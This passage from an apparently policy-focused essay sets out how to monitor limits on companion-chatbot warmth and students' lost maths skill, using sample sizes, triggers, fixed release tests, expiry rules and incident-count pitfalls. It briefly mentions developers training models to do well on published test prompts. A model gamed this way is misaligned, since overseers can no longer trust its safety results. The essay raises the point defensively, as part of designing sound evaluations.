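Dividing the strength barely changes the chatbot once the factor exceeds 3. It would also loosen a limit that began below zero, since −0.3 divided by 3 is −0.1, which allows a warmer model. Dividing the distance from the coldest model forces every chatbot to be cold, which may itself cause harm. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest model at the end of the trial, 15.8% felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at other settings. It would be better to apply the margin to the benchmark response, setting it at a third of a point of distress instead of one point. That gives a limit of 0.05, and the method doesn't depend on where the scale has its zero.

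Margins are usually added because some people are more sensitive. Heavy AI users in the trial reported 11.4 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used AI. But none of the 104 tests for groups that reacted more strongly to companion-like conditions specifically was significant after correction. Heavy users were more attached to every version, so a stricter cap on warmth might not help them more than anyone else. The trial included no minors, so a factor of 2 or 3 for them would be a guess.

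### Triggers and sample sizes

Whoever monitors a limit needs one trigger for a warning and another for action, and enough data to tell a real change from chance. For the maths limit, the evaluator might want an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point fall and a 2.5% chance of acting when nothing has changed. The comparison involves two kinds of problem at two dates, so it needs four averages. The number of answers for each is

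n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.24 / 0.02² ≈ 19,000

where 0.24 is the variance of a single answer when 60% are correct. That makes about 75,000 answers in all, compared with the 6,698 in the study. With that many, two triggers would perform as follows:

| Trigger | Chance of firing if there is no fall | If the true fall is 1 point | If it is 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: estimated fall of 0.7 points | 16% | 66% | 97% |
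| Action: estimated fall of 1.4 points | 2.5% | 29% | 80% |

The trigger for action, which means starting the response agreed in advance, has to be lower than the limit. If the evaluator waited until the estimated fall reached two points, chance error would cause them to miss half of all true two-point falls. A warning should lead only to a larger sample and tests of other explanations, such as poor reading, so a false alarm in one check out of six is tolerable. More frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Over five years, the chance of acting when there has been no fall could reach 12% with yearly checks and 40% with quarterly ones, unless the evaluator raises the trigger to compensate.

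More testing in future cannot fully solve the problem, because researchers cannot go back and test more students from before ChatGPT's release. If we assume that the study's answers were spread evenly over time and between the two kinds of problem, only about 3,000 of them date from before the release. With so small a baseline, researchers could not reliably detect a fall of less than about five points, however many students they test later. McGraw Hill, which owns the platform, may have older records that would help. Otherwise the evaluator would have to start a new baseline in 2027, and should publish the estimated loss up to then alongside it so that readers do not mistake the new baseline for the level before ChatGPT.

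For relationship-seeking, detecting a one-point rise in distress would take about 12,300 people in each group. This assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 28 points, which is close to what the trial's margins of error imply. Only a large developer could run such a trial for every release. A test of the model's behaviour is much cheaper, so it should be the routine trigger, with a human trial every year or two to check that the behaviour still has the same effect.

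### A fixed test across versions

The method Kirk and colleagues used could be developed into a release test. They gave each of the 100 models the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking. If we assume that the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from prompt to prompt, a test with 100 prompts can reliably detect a shift of about 0.18 in steering strength, which is larger than the limit of 0.16. A test with about 1,200 prompts would detect a shift of 0.05 and still cost very little.

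A new version of an AI system should not find it easier to pass a safety test because the test was small. In a non-inferiority test, the new version passes only if the data rule out that it is worse by more than a margin chosen beforehand. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) specifies such a margin in a protocol for monitoring AI advice to professionals. For a companion chatbot, the margin might be a rise of 0.05 in the strength of its warmth (an assumed figure). Each new version should be compared with the same reference version. If each were compared only with its predecessor, five successive rises of 0.04 could all pass, and the chatbot would end up 0.20 warmer.

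The scoring has to stay fixed too. Tempest-Walters gives a precedent from medicine, where early cholesterol tests were too inconsistent for researchers to compare populations until a common reference method covered more than 500 laboratories. The evaluator can keep a set of old replies and rescore them whenever the AI judge changes. Because the replies are the same, any shift in their scores comes from the judge rather than the chatbots. Developers could also train a model to do well on published prompts, so some prompts should stay secret. Even a perfect test of single replies would miss warmth that builds up over weeks of conversation, which is another reason to repeat the human trials.

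The maths limit has a similar weakness. As students start to use AI for graph problems too, the gap between the two kinds of problem may stop growing even as the loss gets worse. Each year the evaluator should test current AI agents on the comparison problems and track the plain score on a fixed, secure set of questions.

### Expiry, tightening and loosening

A limit on relationship-seeking should expire after one year and a limit on lost maths skill after two. Both periods are assumptions. At the recent trend, the median chatbot's relationship-seeking changes by more than the starting value of 0.16 within five months, so a figure based on 2025 products will soon be out of date. The maths limit needs longer because collecting enough supervised tests may take a full school year, and analysing them takes additional time.

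The rule should state what happens if nobody has done the work by the expiry date. Companies have a reason to withhold data if the limit lapses automatically, but automatic renewal can make it permanent without evidence. A fair compromise is to let the limit lapse if developers have supplied the agreed data, and to extend it for six months at a time if they have not.

Before then, certain findings should change the number in either direction:

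| | Lost maths skill | Relationship-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten if | Scores stay low a year after students stop using AI, or weaker students lose at least twice the average | A longer trial links attachment to a concrete harm, such as failed attempts to cut down |
| Loosen if | Poor reading explains the fall, or students still catch a chatbot's errors as well as before | Distress fades within days of stopping, or cooler chatbots leave users worse off |

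Loosening a limit should require the same standard of proof as tightening it. If one cohort study is enough to tighten the limit, another of equal quality should be enough to loosen it. Otherwise, limits tightened after early false alarms would stay in force long after better studies had corrected the error. A null result from a small study should not change the limit.

### Why incident counts cannot be the only trigger

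Counting reports of harm is much cheaper than testing 75,000 students. But three things determine the count:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms reported

Suppose that in one year reports of harm triple, use doubles, and press attention doubles the share of harms that people report. Harm per unit of use has then fallen by a quarter, since 3 / (2 × 2) is 0.75. A trigger based on the number of reports would fire even though the product had become safer.

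Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, therefore estimate the trends in harm and in use separately. Their test case is conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. From one public database they counted 2 such conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from only twelve entries. Nine were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other three, one of which was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. If OpenAI had not published that statement, the count might have been much lower even though users would have been no safer.

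Mengesha and colleagues sort problems into four groups according to whether use and harm per unit of use are rising or falling. They label cases "unclassifiable" when the evidence is too weak, which prevents people from reading missing data as good news. Total harm can still rise in their "mitigating" group, which covers harms that become rarer per unit of use while use grows. If use triples and harm per unit of use halves, total harm rises by half, so a population limit, such as the one on maths scores, could be exceeded in a "mitigating" case. Mengesha and colleagues take the falling rate as a sign that safeguards are working, but it can also fall because the newest users are casual ones.

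Slow harms barely appear in incident counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and other harms that build up slowly rarely produce a reportable event. Every case in the study came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account. Newspapers won't report that a student has become two points worse at word problems, so an incident count would never trigger the maths limit.

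Reporting laws don't fill the gap. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but its definition leaves out many harms, and no one has to combine or publish the reports. California's frontier AI law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to only a handful of developers and to events such as catastrophic harm or security breaches.

Evaluators can correct some of the distortion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven by autonomous cars, and adjusts for the delay between an event and its report. It also uses Google search data to distinguish a rise in risk from a rise in attention. A corrected rate that keeps rising is a good reason to issue a warning about a companion chatbot and start a proper study, but a low rate should never count as evidence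 of safety. Each death or other acute harm needs its own immediate investigation, whatever the rate.

### What developers would have to share

Mengesha and colleagues note that for most AI harms, figures on use either don't exist or aren't public. They add that EU law already requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to collect monitoring data, but specifies no method for analysing them. For the two limits here, an evaluator would need:

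- Monthly users and conversations by age group and purpose, including how many people use the product very heavily.
- The date of every update that changes the model's behaviour, and access to old versions for comparison.
- Results of the company's own randomized tests of warmth or answer-giving, including those that found nothing.
- Complaints, with the dates of the event and the report, and a record of changes to the complaints process, so that a new reporting button doesn't look like a new harm.
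- The number of people who stop using the product, and a way to invite them to take part in follow-up surveys.
- From learning platforms, answers to randomly chosen questions in supervised tests, including any from before ChatGPT.

Companies could supply most of this as totals, without sharing anyone's conversations. They may object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, but an evaluator can keep the figures confidential and publish only the rates.

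Turning the maths limit into a cap on use would require more data. The chatbot company has records of how often a student asks for finished answers, and the learning platform has records of how she does without them, but neither has both. An independent body could link the two for students who consent, remove their names and let researchers analyse the result. Students who consent may differ from those who refuse, and use would still not be random, so confounding would remain. But researchers could compare losses at two, five and ten hours a week, and begin to estimate the dose-response curve needed to set a cap on hours.
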